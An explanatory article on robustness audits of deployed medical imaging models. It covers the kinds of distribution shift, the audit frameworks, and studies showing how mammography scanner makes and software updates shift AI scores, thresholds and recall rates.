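# Auditing a deployed machine-learning model for robustness across imaging devices and other data sources

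## What is a robustness audit of a deployed model?

A robustness audit is a planned test of a finished machine-learning model on data from changed sources or conditions. Auditors report the results against criteria they set beforehand. Most of the experience with such audits comes from medical imaging, where the model is a program that takes in an image, such as a mammogram or a photograph of the retina, and returns a number that rises with the likelihood of disease. Its developers tuned it on many earlier images with known diagnoses. The model counts as deployed once a hospital uses it daily, and the audit does not change it.

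Suppose a clinic buys a model of this kind for a screening program, checks it on its own patients and finds it works well. Two years later the clinic replaces its scanner. The new machine produces images with slightly more contrast, and the model's numbers rise slightly, although the patients are no sicker than before.

The number is the model's score. The model flags every patient whose score is at or above a threshold the clinic has chosen. The table compares the two scanners on the same 1,000 invented patients, 20 with the disease and 980 without, using the same threshold.

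| | Old scanner | New scanner |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged patients among the 20 with the disease | 16 | 18 |
| Flagged patients among the 980 without it | 49 | 147 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 90% |
| Specificity | 95% | 85% |
| Recall rate | 6.5% | 16.5% |
| AUC | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Sensitivity is the share of diseased patients the model flags, and specificity is the share of healthy patients it does not flag. The recall rate is the share of screened people the clinic calls back for further tests. In this example, the clinic calls back everyone the model flags. With the new scanner, it recalls 100 more people and finds two more cases. Some screening programs might accept that tradeoff, but nobody at this clinic decided to make it.

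The AUC (short for "area under the curve") is the probability that a randomly chosen diseased patient scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. It does not depend on the threshold. Here every score rose by the same amount, so the order of the patients and the AUC stayed the same, and a clinic that checked only the AUC would have noticed no change. The shift worsened both the recall rate and the model's probability calibration, which is the agreement between predicted risks and observed frequencies. Of the patients to whom a model assigns a 10% risk, about one in ten should turn out to have the disease. *Toward universal representations of the living*, a paper on medical models meant to work across hospitals, cites an example from practice, in which models for acute kidney injury studied by Davis and colleagues kept ranking patients well while their calibration got steadily worse.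 The clinic could choose a new threshold for the new scanner without changing the model. Many papers also call this step "calibration", but "threshold resetting" is a clearer name because the step does not make the predicted risks accurate.

### Five kinds of distribution shift

The replaced scanner is an example of distribution shift, a difference between the data a model was built on and the data it receives in use. The usual vocabulary for medical images comes from *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2020). The paper uses X for the image, Y for what the model has to predict, D for the setting, such as a hospital or data set, and Z for the patient's real anatomy. Nobody observes Z directly, and the image records it with varying accuracy. Each kind of shift is then a change in one probability distribution between settings.

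| Shift | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Acquisition | $P_D(X \mid Z)$, the way anatomy turns into an image | A clinic replaces its scanner with another maker's |
| Population | $P_D(Z)$, the anatomy of the people examined | A model built on middle-aged patients meets patients over 80 |
| Prevalence | $P_D(Y)$, how common the disease is | A model built on a half-diseased research collection goes into screening |
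| Annotation | $P_D(Y \mid X)$, the label that people give to the same image | Readers at one hospital count a borderline lesion as disease, and readers at another do not |
| Manifestation | $P_D(Z \mid Y)$, the way the disease shows itself in the body | Patients at one hospital arrive later, with larger tumors |

Acquisition shift includes more than a change of manufacturer. *RadEdit* (2023), a paper on stress-testing models with artificially edited images, also counts changes in scanner hardware, scanner software and imaging protocol, and lists resolution, contrast, patient positioning and markings on the image among the things that can vary. A software update on the old scanner would therefore count as acquisition shift.

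Much of the machine-learning literature uses a coarser term, covariate shift. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) defines it for a source setting s and a target setting t by two conditions:

$$P_s(X) \neq P_t(X), \qquad P_s(Y \mid X) = P_t(Y \mid X)$$

The images differ, but the true relation between image and disease stays the same. That review puts differences in scanners, protocols and patient populations under this heading. The stable relation does not guarantee accurate predictions, because a model fitted in setting s only approximates it, and the approximation may be poor for images unlike any in its training data. The heading also combines differences between machines with differences between patients, and *Causality matters in medical imaging* introduces the anatomy Z to separate them.

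An auditor needs to distinguish these kinds of shift because different causes can have the same effect on a model's outputs. When the clinic's flags more than double, the cause might be the scanner or an increase in disease. Roschewitz and colleagues (2024), in *Automatic dataset shift identification to support safe deployment of medical imaging AI*, point out that changes in image characteristics and in prevalence can affect outputs in similar ways but need different remedies. A light correction of the outputs often fixes a prevalence shift, but it assumes that nothing else has changed. Methods that correct well for an acquisition shift fail if the prevalence has changed. Two of the other kinds may have no easy remedy. According to Castro and colleagues, annotation shift can force a hospital to relabel part of its data, and nobody can correct a manifestation shift without strong assumptions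 about the form the differences take.

### What makes a test an audit

Oala, Murchison and colleagues (2021), in *Machine Learning for Health*, describe an audit as a detailed assessment of a tool at one or more steps of its life cycle, which ends in a comprehensive standardized report on its strengths and limitations. Most of the tests that developers and hospitals routinely run on models are not audits. The description implies several conditions for a robustness audit of a deployed model. The auditors test one identified version of the model, because results for version 2.1 are little evidence of how version 3.0 will perform. They state which use, patients and devices the audit covers. They write down what would count as failure before they see any results, because almost any number can look tolerable afterwards. Someone with the authority to restrict or stop the model's use has to receive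 the report and be accountable for what happens next.

An audit differs from a developer's internal validation in purpose and data. The developer typically tests the model on cases held back from its own collection, often from the same scanners that supplied the training images, and can still change the model if the results are poor. Continuous monitoring follows live results for as long as the model is in use, whereas an audit has a defined sample and an end. *Refined Exclusion in Medical AI* shows all three in sequence, using the example of a hospital considering a chest X-ray model. Before purchase, the vendor supplies its own figures, including the mix of sites and devices behind them. The hospital then tests the model locally across its relevant scanners and patient groups, and begins monitoring only after a staged introduction. If a group has too few cases for a stable estimate, the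 hospital's committee records a gap in the evidence and does not infer that the model is safe for that group, a practice worth copying in any audit.

The definition does not depend much on who performs the test. Oala and colleagues envision an independent body, perhaps appointed by a government, but they also expect manufacturers to use the same methods for their own quality control.

### Where the idea came from

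Early audits of algorithms were mostly done by outsiders, who examined deployed systems for harm. In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) proposed a framework for organizations to audit their own systems before release, because tracing a problem to its source can be difficult or impossible once a system is in use. The framework has five stages (scoping, mapping, artifact collection, testing and reflection), and each produces its own documents. It was meant for any kind of artificial intelligence, and its main purpose was to check whether development had followed the organization's declared principles.

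Auditing developed separately in medicine. In 2018 the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the United Nations agency for communications technology, and the World Health Organization (WHO) set up a joint focus group to create a standard way to assess health models. In *ML4H Auditing*, Oala, Fehr and colleagues (2020) tried the group's draft procedure on three models whose developers could share both the model and test data. One detected diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, in photographs of the retina. Another distinguished people with Alzheimer's disease from healthy older adults using age, gender and brain volumes measured on MRI scans. The third classified images of single white blood cells to help diagnose leukemia.

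The team tested robustness by artificially disturbing the input data and measuring how much the results changed. For the retinopathy model, they applied 16 kinds of disturbance to the images, each at three strengths. The model's error on clean images was 0.22. Its average error over the three strengths (calculated from the sums printed in the paper) was 0.24 with slight warping, 0.36 with pixelation, 0.49 with changed brightness, 0.89 with changed contrast and 0.99 with simulated frost. Oala and colleagues concluded that the model was highly robust to changes in brightness, pixelation and motion blur, and less so to contrast and noise. That conclusion is generous, given that the error more than doubled when brightness changed, and it shows why an audit needs a criterion set in advance. The team had one for fairness between patient groups, requiring each group's error rate to be between 0.8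 and 1.25 times that of a reference group, but the main text gives no such limit for robustness.

The other two models showed milder problems, and the evidence for them was weaker. Noise in the age and brain measurements noticeably shifted the Alzheimer's scores, while changes to the recorded gender barely affected them. The blood-cell classifier withstood most of 16 disturbances in a test on only 73 images, but some disturbances made it more confident in wrong answers.

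The paper's most informative result about scanners is reported under bias. The Alzheimer's data came from two research collections, and the model missed 15% of the patients in one and 31% in the other. The groups were small (129 and 67 people) and the confidence intervals just overlap, so the gap may be partly chance. If it is real, it could come from the machines, the patients or the diagnostic labels, and the auditors had no way to tell which. The test also broke the rule that the audited model should stay fixed, because the developers had kept no separate test set and the auditors had to retrain the model on three quarters of the data and test it on the rest.

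None of the three audits compared real devices. Oala and colleagues concede that simulated frost has little to do with medicine and that nobody could yet generate the flaws that arise when staff handle and prepare samples. They advised the retinopathy developers to record which camera took each picture at each site. A year later, Oala and colleagues described the lack of such records as a general obstacle, because an auditor cannot check whether performance holds up on a different device without knowing the device type and its settings.

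The focus group closed in 2023. Its final report, ITU's *Shaping ethics, regulation and standardization in AI for health*, counts 36 finished documents, which went to an ITU study group for use in developing technical standards. The report describes the work as "far from complete". The documents are not binding, and ITU's *Overview of the FG-AI4H deliverables* (2023) notes that it is informative and contains no mandatory provisions. A successor, the Global Initiative on AI for Health, has added the World Intellectual Property Organization as a partner. At its meeting in Singapore in March 2025, the working group on evaluation planned toolkits for governments and stated that it could not certify or evaluate particular products (ITU, 2025). In July 2026 the three agencies presented joint guidelines on intellectual property, data governance and regulatory pathways, as Health Policy Watch reported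 in *As Artificial Intelligence Drives Health Innovations, UN Agencies Launch Joint Strategic Guidelines*. WHO's *Global call for AI for health case studies* announced a further meeting in Hangzhou for that September. Eight years of work have produced guidance and a community of experts, but not the independent auditing body that Oala and colleagues had in mind.

### The five stages of a medical audit

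*The medical algorithmic audit* (Liu, Glocker and colleagues, 2022) adapts the five stages from Raji and colleagues to focus on patient safety. It is written for two kinds of auditor. Developers can change the model, while users, such as the clinic with the new scanner, cannot change it but control the circumstances of its use.

Scoping defines what the model is for. Regulators require the developer to state the product's intended use, including the condition and patients it is meant for, and the clinic would check whether its own practice, including the new machine, falls within that statement. The clinic also writes down the impact it wants, such as earlier diagnosis without many unnecessary recalls, because two clinics may want different things from the same product. The same document lists outcomes so severe that they should never occur.

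During mapping, the auditors trace the path of the data from the scanner to the model, and of the result from the model to a decision about a patient. They list what could go wrong and rank the risks, using an engineering method called failure modes and effects analysis. They also settle who will take part and what access they need. A new scanner affects the selection and handling of input data, which Liu and colleagues call crucial at this stage, though they note that reports sometimes describe it poorly.

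Artifact collection means gathering the model's version and design summary, earlier evaluations, descriptions of the data sets, a diagram of every processing step, and the images themselves. Liu and colleagues give low priority to the complete training data, because a model can make almost no errors on the cases it was trained on and still do badly elsewhere. A description of those data is more useful to the auditor, since it may show that one make of scanner was rare or absent. Correct diagnoses for recent patients are harder to obtain. Hospitals do not routinely establish them for every case, so the auditors may have to rely on weaker sources such as reports of adverse events.

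Liu and colleagues propose several approaches for the testing stage. In exploratory error analysis, the auditors go through the model's mistakes and look for something they share. They can also look for patterns in the images alone. In brain scans from four sites, a standard statistical summary showed that the largest differences between images corresponded to the site where they were taken. Careful preprocessing reduced these differences, but a model trained on the raw scans could easily have learned to recognize the hospital. In subgroup testing, the auditors compute results separately for defined sets of cases, and Liu and colleagues suggest the scanner as one of the variables for defining them. They reproduce an example of a model that detects collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Its AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 in patients who already had a chest drain and 0.77 in those who did not, so the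 model was partly detecting the treatment and was weakest in the untreated patients, who most needed a diagnosis. Testing small subgroups produces false alarms and misses real problems, so Liu and colleagues treat such a finding as a lead to confirm in a larger sample. Adversarial testing means deliberately searching for conditions that make the model fail. One group used it to find that side markers and shoulder position could mislead a model for detecting COVID-19.

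In the reflection stage, the developer and the clinic decide how to act on the results. The developer might retrain the model, move its threshold or narrow the instructions for use. The clinic can add human checks, stop using the model on images from the new scanner, or withdraw it. Liu and colleagues recommend considering "hard stop" thresholds, which are minimum levels of performance, agreed in advance, below which the product is taken out of use immediately. But they do not require a pass mark in every audit, and they warn against arbitrary cutoffs for the risk rankings from the mapping stage. A robustness audit that is meant to end in a pass or a fail is therefore stricter than the framework it is based on. The stage ends with a summary report that developers and users share, and a plan for the next audit.

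### Outputs only, or access to the internals

Hospitals can rarely inspect the code of the products they buy, because vendors protect it. An auditor can still submit images and collect the results, which Liu and colleagues call a black box audit. They think it gives most of the benefit of full access, and they want developers to provide a web portal or a programming interface for this. If the product returns its score, the auditor can calculate every figure in the table of 1,000 patients. If it returns only "flag" or "no flag", the auditor can still calculate sensitivity, specificity and recall rate, but not the AUC or the calibration, and cannot tell which threshold would work better.

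Experts can audit a product from the records it leaves behind. *A retrospective audit of an artificial intelligence software* describes how a British company that reads hospital scans remotely reviewed its tool for detecting bleeding inside the skull. Thirty radiologists looked first at the original CT scan and then at the original report and the image that the software had produced. The method doesn't require the vendor's cooperation, but it takes a lot of specialist time. To save time, the company had only one auditor evaluate each patient, so the audit could not measure how often two auditors would have disagreed.

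With access to a model's internals (a white box audit), an auditor can look for problems that do not yet show in the outputs. A modern image model first converts each picture into a long list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. *Toward universal representations of the living* proposes freezing this part of the model and training a small second program to predict, from the list alone, which hospital, device or protocol an image came from. If the predictions are mostly right, the representation still contains information about the source. This is a realistic concern. The paper cites work by Zech and colleagues, whose networks could tell from a chest X-ray, almost without error, which hospital system had taken it. The proposed test is most useful when the overall AUC still looks acceptable. But it does not prove that the score depends on the source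 information, and to establish that, the auditor has to compare scores across devices.

Heat maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced a result, are the more familiar use of internal access, but they were of limited use in the trial audits. The retinopathy model's maps were so noisy that the team suspected the model was ignoring the relevant parts of the eye, but they could not find a pattern in its errors. The blood-cell classifier ran on software so old that only one mapping method still worked with it. The developers whom Oala and colleagues interviewed found that heat maps can expose undesired behavior but only partly explain a model's mistakes.

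## How does a change of imaging device change a model's results?

In the invented clinic, the new scanner raised every patient's score by the same amount, so a new threshold would have restored the old results. Real machines alter images less evenly. A mammography unit can change an image at several points before the model receives it, and some of these changes affect certain patients more than others. Two models can also respond to the same machine in opposite ways. Most of the evidence comes from breast screening, because screening programs examine many women and often use several makes of machine at once.

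### From the X-ray tube to the model

During a mammogram, a paddle flattens the breast. As Goldring, Cooke and colleagues (2026) explain in *Subcategorisation of Data for AI Models in Healthcare*, paddles come in several sizes, and some flex or curve, so the same breast tissue can spread out differently under different paddles. Thicker breasts need longer exposures and higher-energy X-rays, and the higher energy reduces the contrast between a tumor and the tissue around it.

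The make of machine also affects the energy of the X-rays. They come from a metal target, the anode, and pass through a thin metal filter before reaching the breast. Riveira-Martin, Rodríguez-Ruiz and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-vendor robustness analysis of a commercial artificial intelligence system*, compared Siemens and Hologic machines, both with tungsten anodes. The Siemens machines used a rhodium filter for every breast, whereas the Hologic machines switched to a silver filter for breasts thicker than about 70 millimeters.

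The detector converts the X-rays that pass through the breast into pixels, and its design affects image sharpness and noise. Hologic's detectors use amorphous selenium and have pixels 70 micrometers wide, while GE's use a caesium iodide phosphor and have pixels 100 micrometers wide, according to Hickman, Gomes and colleagues (2025) in *Assessing the generalisation of artificial intelligence across mammography manufacturers*. Contrast matters most for cancers that appear as soft lumps, while Riveira-Martin and colleagues consider resolution and noise more important for those that appear as clusters of tiny calcium specks. A new detector could therefore make one kind of cancer harder to find without affecting the other.

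A higher radiation dose generally makes a mammogram less noisy but increases the risk to the woman, and hospitals balance the two differently. Mackenzie, Loveland and colleagues (2026), in *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings*, collected the recorded settings of 498 British machines. The Siemens machines ran at between 80% and 150% of the manufacturer's standard dose, and only 32% of them ran at the standard dose. Those on reduced doses used a technique for thinner breasts that omits the grid normally used to absorb scattered X-rays and instead corrects for the scatter in software.

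The machine then corrects the image for defective pixels and uneven sensitivity. The corrected image, labeled "for processing", has a wider range of brightness than the human eye can distinguish. The manufacturer's software compresses that range, and may also sharpen edges and suppress noise, to produce the "for presentation" image that radiologists read. Commercial models generally receive this version too, because hospitals rarely keep the unprocessed data that developers would need for training. A model therefore depends on software that another company designed for human readers and can change at any time.

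That software varies a great deal. Mackenzie and colleagues counted seven models of machine, each running between two and seven versions of workstation software. The 43 machines of one model, the Siemens Inspiration, had ten different processing versions or settings, and one screening unit had a setting found nowhere else in the survey. They recorded settings but did not run a model on the images, so their audit shows the variety a product would encounter in one country, but not how much that variety would worsen a model's results.

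*Influence of Mammography Acquisition Parameters on AI and Radiologist Interpretive Performance* (2025) examines how exposure settings relate to errors in reading 28,278 mammograms, of which 324 led to a cancer diagnosis within a year. It covers the 11 best models from a public competition, the DREAM Challenge, along with the competition's ensemble, which combines several models. Sensitivity varied with the settings by up to 10 percentage points, and specificity by up to 5. For each standard deviation of extra exposure, the ensemble's specificity fell by 4.5 points, while the radiologists' specificity did not measurably change. Stronger compression lowered the radiologists' specificity by 1.3 points and had no measurable effect on the AI. Higher tube voltage slightly raised specificity for both, according to AuntMinnie's *Mammography acquisition parameters affect both AI, radiologist reads*.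 A hospital therefore cannot infer from its radiologists' steady results that a model's performance is also steady.

These are associations in ordinary patient records. Machines give thicker breasts more radiation, so an apparent effect of exposure may partly be an effect of the breast, even though the researchers adjusted for several clinical factors. In Riveira-Martin and colleagues' data, the rank correlation between thickness and dose was 0.85 on the Hologic machines. Using an artificial breast, or phantom, avoids this problem. Alström, Bjerkén and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the robustness of AI lesion risk scores at different exposure settings*, imaged the same phantom with the same lesion at different tube voltages, exposures and anode-filter combinations. At ordinary clinical settings, the average lesion score was 42, with a standard deviation of 9. The lesion did not change,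 so a product's score for one tumor can presumably vary somewhat between exposures even on a single machine.

### Moved scores and lost ranking

All these changes can affect a model's results in two ways, and the difference determines whether a new threshold will help. Suppose that a case with score s on the old machine would get the score g(s) on the new one, and that g always preserves order, so that a higher old score means a higher new score. The AUC then stays the same, as it did in the invented clinic, but the sensitivity changes. If S₁ is the old score of a randomly chosen diseased patient, the sensitivity at the old threshold t becomes

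$$P\big(g(S_1) \geq t\big) = P\big(S_1 \geq g^{-1}(t)\big)$$

Keeping the threshold at t on the new machine has the same effect as using the threshold g⁻¹(t) on the old one, so the clinic gets the sensitivity and specificity that the model would have had on the old machine at that threshold. Moving the threshold to g(t) restores the old results exactly.

The ranking itself gets worse when the new machine changes some patients' scores more than others'. Suppose one woman has a cancer that shows as a lump and scores 80, another has a cancer that shows as calcium specks and scores 70, and a healthy woman scores 50. Any threshold between 50 and 70 separates the women with cancer from the healthy woman. If the new machine's software smooths the image and blurs the specks, the second woman's score might drop to 40. A threshold of 40 or lower then flags all three women, and any higher threshold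 misses her cancer. The scores no longer contain the information needed to separate the women with cancer from the healthy woman, so doing so would require a different model or a different image.

The two effects can occur together. An auditor can tell them apart by calculating the AUC for each device and comparing it with sensitivity and specificity at the threshold in use.

### A software update that tripled recalls

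The best-documented case of a shift in a model's scores comes from the breast screening service in Grampian, Scotland. In *Impact of Different Mammography Systems on Artificial Intelligence Performance* (2023), de Vries, Colosimo and colleagues tested Mia, a commercial product from Kheiron Medical Technologies, on three years of past mammograms. The service's five machines were all Hologic Selenia Dimensions, and the researchers knew of no differences between them at the start. Kheiron had trained and tested Mia on several makes, including Hologic, but nobody had evaluated it on the Selenia Dimensions. Kheiron ran Mia without access to the patients' outcomes, and university researchers analyzed the results.

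The data covered 55,916 screens and 450 cancers detected at screening. Mia ranked the screens well, with an AUC of 0.95, but the threshold that Kheiron had set in advance, 0.1117 on a scale from 0 to 1, was much too low for these images. At that threshold, Mia would have recalled 47.7% of the women, compared with the 5.0% whom the service recalled. It flagged 97.3% of the cancers, but its specificity was only 52.7%.

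Kheiron then used part of the data to choose a new threshold of 0.2938. When the researchers plotted the monthly recall rates at this threshold, they saw a sudden rise on four of the five machines, at different dates. Using the information stored with the images, they traced the rise to an update of the machines' software from version 1.7 to version 1.8. Mia had not changed. Between 8.3% and 13.2% of women a month would have been recalled with the old software, and between 23.8% and 38.6% with the new software.

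The first human reader's results barely changed. That reader's monthly recall rate ranged from 3.8% to 6.9% before the update and from 2.5% to 7.9% after it, sensitivity went from 85.4% to 87.9%, and specificity went from 95.1% to 95.6%. This is strong evidence that the update caused the rise, because one machine switched in 2016 and the others in 2019, and a change in the women attending is unlikely to have coincided with each update.

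The update explains part of the problem, but not all of it. Only about 18% of the screens came after it. Even if Mia had flagged all of those at the preset threshold, it would still have had to flag about 36% of the earlier screens to reach 47.7% overall (calculated from the paper's counts). The threshold was therefore already unsuitable for the old software. The cause of that earlier mismatch is less certain, because both the patients and the machines in Grampian differed from those in the places where Kheiron had developed the product.

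Using a separate threshold for each software version lowered the recall rate to 13.0% on the screens not used to choose thresholds. On those screens, Mia would have caught 277 of the 303 cancers, while the first reader caught 261 and recalled 5.4% of the women. Mia would also have recalled 47 of 138 women whose cancers were found only between screening rounds. But 13.0% is still above the 9% that the British program accepts, and the rate still varied between machines, from 11.9% to 15.5%.

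It is unclear whether the ranking also survived the update, because the AUC of 0.95 combines both versions and mostly describes the old one, and de Vries and colleagues do not give an AUC for version 1.8 alone. The machine that switched in 2016 ran the new software for most of the study. With the separate thresholds, Mia flagged 26 of the 31 cancers imaged on it (84%), compared with 91% to 94% on the three other machines with more than a handful of cancers, at a similar specificity. With only 31 cancers, that gap could easily be due to chance.

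### A product trained on both makes

Riveira-Martin and colleagues found more reassuring results. They ran Transpara, a product of the Dutch company ScreenPoint Medical, on 17,777 consecutive screening examinations from one European institution. About two thirds came from Siemens machines and one third from Hologic machines, and ScreenPoint had trained Transpara on images from both makes. The AUC was 0.93 on Siemens and 0.92 on Hologic, which was not a significant difference. It also did not differ significantly by the women's age, breast density or breast thickness. The researchers concluded that Transpara's accuracy was independent of the equipment.

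That is a fair reading for the ranking, although the data included only 81 cancers on Siemens machines and 33 on Hologic. The confidence interval for the difference in AUC runs from −0.05 to 0.07, so the study could have missed a modest loss. On the Hologic machines, the AUC was 0.85 in the half of examinations with lower radiation doses and 0.96 in the half with higher doses. The paper describes this difference as not significant, but the confidence interval it reports, 0.003 to 0.23, just excludes zero.

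The median score, on a scale from 1 to 10, was 5.83 on Siemens and 4.86 on Hologic. At the same threshold, sensitivity was 90.1% on Siemens and 81.8% on Hologic, and specificity was 86.4% and 89.7%. The gap in sensitivity may be due to chance because it depends on so few cancers, but the gap in specificity is not, because it comes from more than 17,000 healthy women, of whom the product flagged 13.6% on Siemens and 10.3% on Hologic. A clinic that switched from Siemens to Hologic would have about a quarter fewer false alarms, and one that switched the other way would have about a third more. This change is much milder than the one in Grampian, and the product's developer had used images from both manufacturers.

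### Three machines in St Gallen

A Swiss study found a much larger gap between makes. In *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices*, Blum, Morant and colleagues (2026) ran ProFound AI, made by the American company iCAD, on 22,673 mammograms from six sites in the canton of St Gallen. The sites used three models of machine, all covered by the product's license. The product gives each examination a score of up to 100. The researchers chose the threshold that maximized the sum of sensitivity and specificity, first for all machines together and then for each one. They also counted cancers that appeared within a year of a normal screening result.

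| | Siemens Inspiration | GE Pristina | Philips MicroDose L50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mammograms | 11,773 | 5,136 | 5,764 |
| Cancers | 74 | 21 | 35 |
| Median score, all women | 10 | 8 | 3 |
| Median score, cancers detected at screening | 75 | 74 | 28 |
| Sensitivity at the common threshold of 23 | 90.5% | 90.5% | 65.7% |
| Specificity at the common threshold | 76.9% | 77.6% | 95.4% |
| Device-specific threshold | 37 | 30 | 16 |
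| Sensitivity at that threshold | 87.8% | 90.5% | 77.1% |
| Specificity at that threshold | 87.6% | 83.1% | 92.0% |

Most of the difference is a shift in scores. Philips images scored about ten points lower than the others on average, even after adjustment for breast density, age and other characteristics of the women. With the same threshold for all devices, the product therefore flagged only 5.0% of Philips examinations, against 23.5% of Siemens examinations, and missed 12 of the 35 Philips cancers. The overall sensitivity of 83.8% does not show this difference.

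Lower scores also matter where people read them directly. A score of 28 was typical of a cancer on Philips images, but three quarters of the cancers detected at screening on Siemens images scored 56 or more. A radiologist used to Siemens images could therefore find a 28 on a Philips image reassuring. Blum and colleagues warn of this error and report that the screening program and its radiologists had not known about the difference between machines.

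It is harder to tell whether the model's ranking was also worse on Philips images. With a threshold chosen for the Philips machine, the model's sensitivity was only 77.1%, and Blum and colleagues judge the performance poor enough to raise the option of not using the product on that machine. Human readers had found 33 of the same 35 cancers, but this comparison favors them because it leaves out cancers that nobody has yet found. Specificity was also highest on Philips images among the three machines, so some of the lower sensitivity may reflect a stricter threshold rather than worse ranking. The average of sensitivity and specificity was 84.6% on Philips and 87.7% on Siemens, with widely overlapping confidence intervals. The results suggest that the ranking was somewhat less accurate on Philips images, but 35 cancers are too few to establish this. The researchers also chose and tested each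 threshold on the same women, which tends to make the device-specific results look better than they are.

Blum and colleagues favor training as the explanation. An iCAD executive told them the company had used around 6 million images, mostly from Siemens, GE and Hologic machines, but iCAD has not published details. Blum and colleagues also mention differences in image quality and in the type of image the product receives as possible causes, but their data cannot separate the three.

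### The opposite result in Sweden

Swedish data show that models do not always score images from Philips machines too low. Schurz, Solander and colleagues (2025), in *Simulating mismatch between calibration and target population in AI for mammography*, used VAI.B, a Swedish platform for testing breast imaging products on past examinations from three regions. One region used Philips machines and the other two used GE. The researchers tested Lunit INSIGHT MMG, Vara and Therapixel MammoScreen, but did not identify which results belonged to which product.

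The researchers tested what would happen if a hospital set its threshold using images from the wrong manufacturer. For each product, they used images from one manufacturer to choose the threshold at which the product would detect as many cancers as two radiologists reading the same images. They then applied that threshold to images from the other manufacturer and compared the results with those from a correctly chosen threshold.

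| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philips threshold on GE images: cancers detected | −30.0% | −13.1% | −32.5% |
| Philips threshold on GE images: false-positive rate | −78.2% | −39.2% | −70.2% |
| GE threshold on Philips images: cancers detected | +33.4% | +10.6% | +33.0% |
| GE threshold on Philips images: false-positive rate | +442% | +62.9% | +436% |

Two of the products would have raised more than five times as many false alarms to find the extra cancers in the third row, so the higher detection is not an overall improvement. Among the mismatches that Schurz and colleagues simulated, including age, breast density and type of cancer, the make of machine had by far the largest effect. Product 2's results changed much less than those of the other two products, so the size of a device effect depends on the model as well as the machine.

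In the Swedish data of Schurz and colleagues, a threshold set on Philips images was too high for GE images with all three products. This implies that cancers scored higher on Philips than on GE, although the paper does not publish the score distributions. In St Gallen the difference was reversed, with the typical cancer scoring 28 on Philips and 74 on GE. The ranking also differed between devices in Sweden, where all three products had a significantly higher AUC on Philips images. The product is not the only possible reason for the reversal, because the two countries may have used different models and software versions, and the Swedish images were older (2008 to 2019, against 2022 and 2023). A hospital therefore cannot use another product's results to predict the direction of a device effect and correct for it in advance.

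The manufacturer's name also describes the device only crudely. The AUC differed significantly between the two Swedish regions that both used GE devices, although the women in both regions were similar. Schurz and colleagues suspect that differences in equipment and software versions explain the gap.

### When the device predicts the disease

A model can come to depend on a device because of how its developers assembled the training images. Suppose a collection contains images of 100 women with cancer and 100 without. A cancer hospital with machine A supplied images of 90 of the women with cancer and 10 of the healthy women, and a screening center with machine B supplied the rest. A program could score every image from A as 1 and every image from B as 0, using no information about the breast itself. In random pairs of one woman with cancer and one without, the woman with cancer would score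 higher 81% of the time, lower 1% of the time, and the same 18% of the time. Counting ties as half, the program's AUC would be 0.90 for the whole collection but 0.50 among the women examined on either machine alone.

Machine-learning researchers call such a cue a shortcut. A network learns by adjusting itself until it makes fewer errors on the training images, and recognizing the machine is an easy way to make fewer errors on this collection. Even a model that had also learned everything about tumors would use the cue. If the device d can be recognized from the image x, the best possible prediction for the collection is

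$$\log\frac{P(Y=1\mid x)}{P(Y=0\mid x)} = \log\frac{p(x\mid Y=1,d)}{p(x\mid Y=0,d)} + \log\frac{P(Y=1\mid d)}{P(Y=0\mid d)}$$

where Y = 1 means that the woman has cancer. The first term on the right is the evidence in the breast itself. The last term is a bonus or penalty for the machine. In this collection the odds of cancer are 9 to 1 on machine A and 1 to 9 on machine B, so identical evidence in the breast leads to odds 81 times as high on A. A screening program that later uses machine A inherits that bonus, although fewer than 1 in 100 of its women have cancer.

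In this ideal case, the shortcut only shifts the scores, and women examined on the same machine keep the same ranking. A real network may do worse, because once it can predict most of the labels from the machine, the remaining errors provide less training signal for learning what tumors look like. A shortcut requires that the network can recognize where an image came from, and the chest X-ray work by Zech and colleagues showed that this condition is easy to meet. Public information is usually not enough to judge whether a particular commercial product relies on such a cue, because vendors rarely publish how many diseased and healthy patients each device contributed.

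The same imbalance in a test set can mislead an auditor even when the model is sound. Schurz and colleagues showed this with deliberately skewed test sets. The AUC of all three products rose significantly when the cancers came from Philips machines and the healthy women from GE machines, and fell significantly when the makes were swapped, although the products were the same. AUC compares the scores of women with cancer and healthy women in pairs. In a mixed collection, some pairs include one woman from each machine, so a difference between the machines' scores can raise or lower the AUC for reasons unrelated to cancer.

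The imbalance can arise unintentionally when healthy cases and cancers come from different years. Schurz and colleagues also combined healthy women from early years with cancers from later years and set thresholds on the combined data. When they applied those thresholds to representative data, the false-positive rate rose by 87% to 130%. They attribute this mainly to changes in the machines' models and software over the period.

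### Models trained on a single make

The clearest evidence that models can rank cases less accurately after a change of device comes from researchers who train their own models and so know exactly which machines supplied the images. Hickman and colleagues trained one network on Hologic mammograms and another on GE mammograms, each from 2,169 women. The networks had to identify the quarter of women with the densest breasts, as measured by commercial software, so the results concern density, not cancer.

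The Hologic model had an AUC of 0.98 on new Hologic images, 0.90 on Siemens images and 0.56 on GE images, which is little better than guessing. The GE model reached 0.97 on GE images but only 0.68 and 0.63 on the other two makes. A third network, trained on equal numbers of images from all three makes, did best overall but was still weaker on GE images. To check whether chance in training explained these gaps, Hickman and colleagues trained five more Hologic models on separate groups of women. All five had AUCs between 0.974 and 0.982 on Hologic images.

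No threshold would make the Hologic model work on GE images, because its scores there no longer separated dense from less dense breasts. The cause could be the detectors or the processing software, and Hickman and colleagues propose repeating the experiment with unprocessed images to find out. The women examined on Siemens machines were older and had denser breasts than the others, so differences between patients may explain part of the Siemens results. But the worst result came from the Hologic and GE pair, whose patients were much more alike.

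The pattern also appears outside mammography. Guo, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of Scanner Domain Shift on Deep Learning Performance*, ran similar experiments on seven public collections of MRI scans, CT scans and chest X-rays. They divided each collection by scanner manufacturer, trained networks on one part, and tested them on new patients from both parts. They repeated every experiment ten times with different random divisions of the patients.

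Guo and colleagues list 13 comparisons, and the AUC was lower on the unfamiliar scanners in 10 of them. The average change in AUC was −0.097 for MRI, −0.067 for X-ray and −0.02 for CT. They think CT is least affected because its acquisition settings are much more standardized. In MRI, operators choose timing and angle settings that directly change the contrast between tissues, and these choices differ between scanner makes. The evidence is uneven, since the X-ray average comes from a single collection and the MRI average from two.

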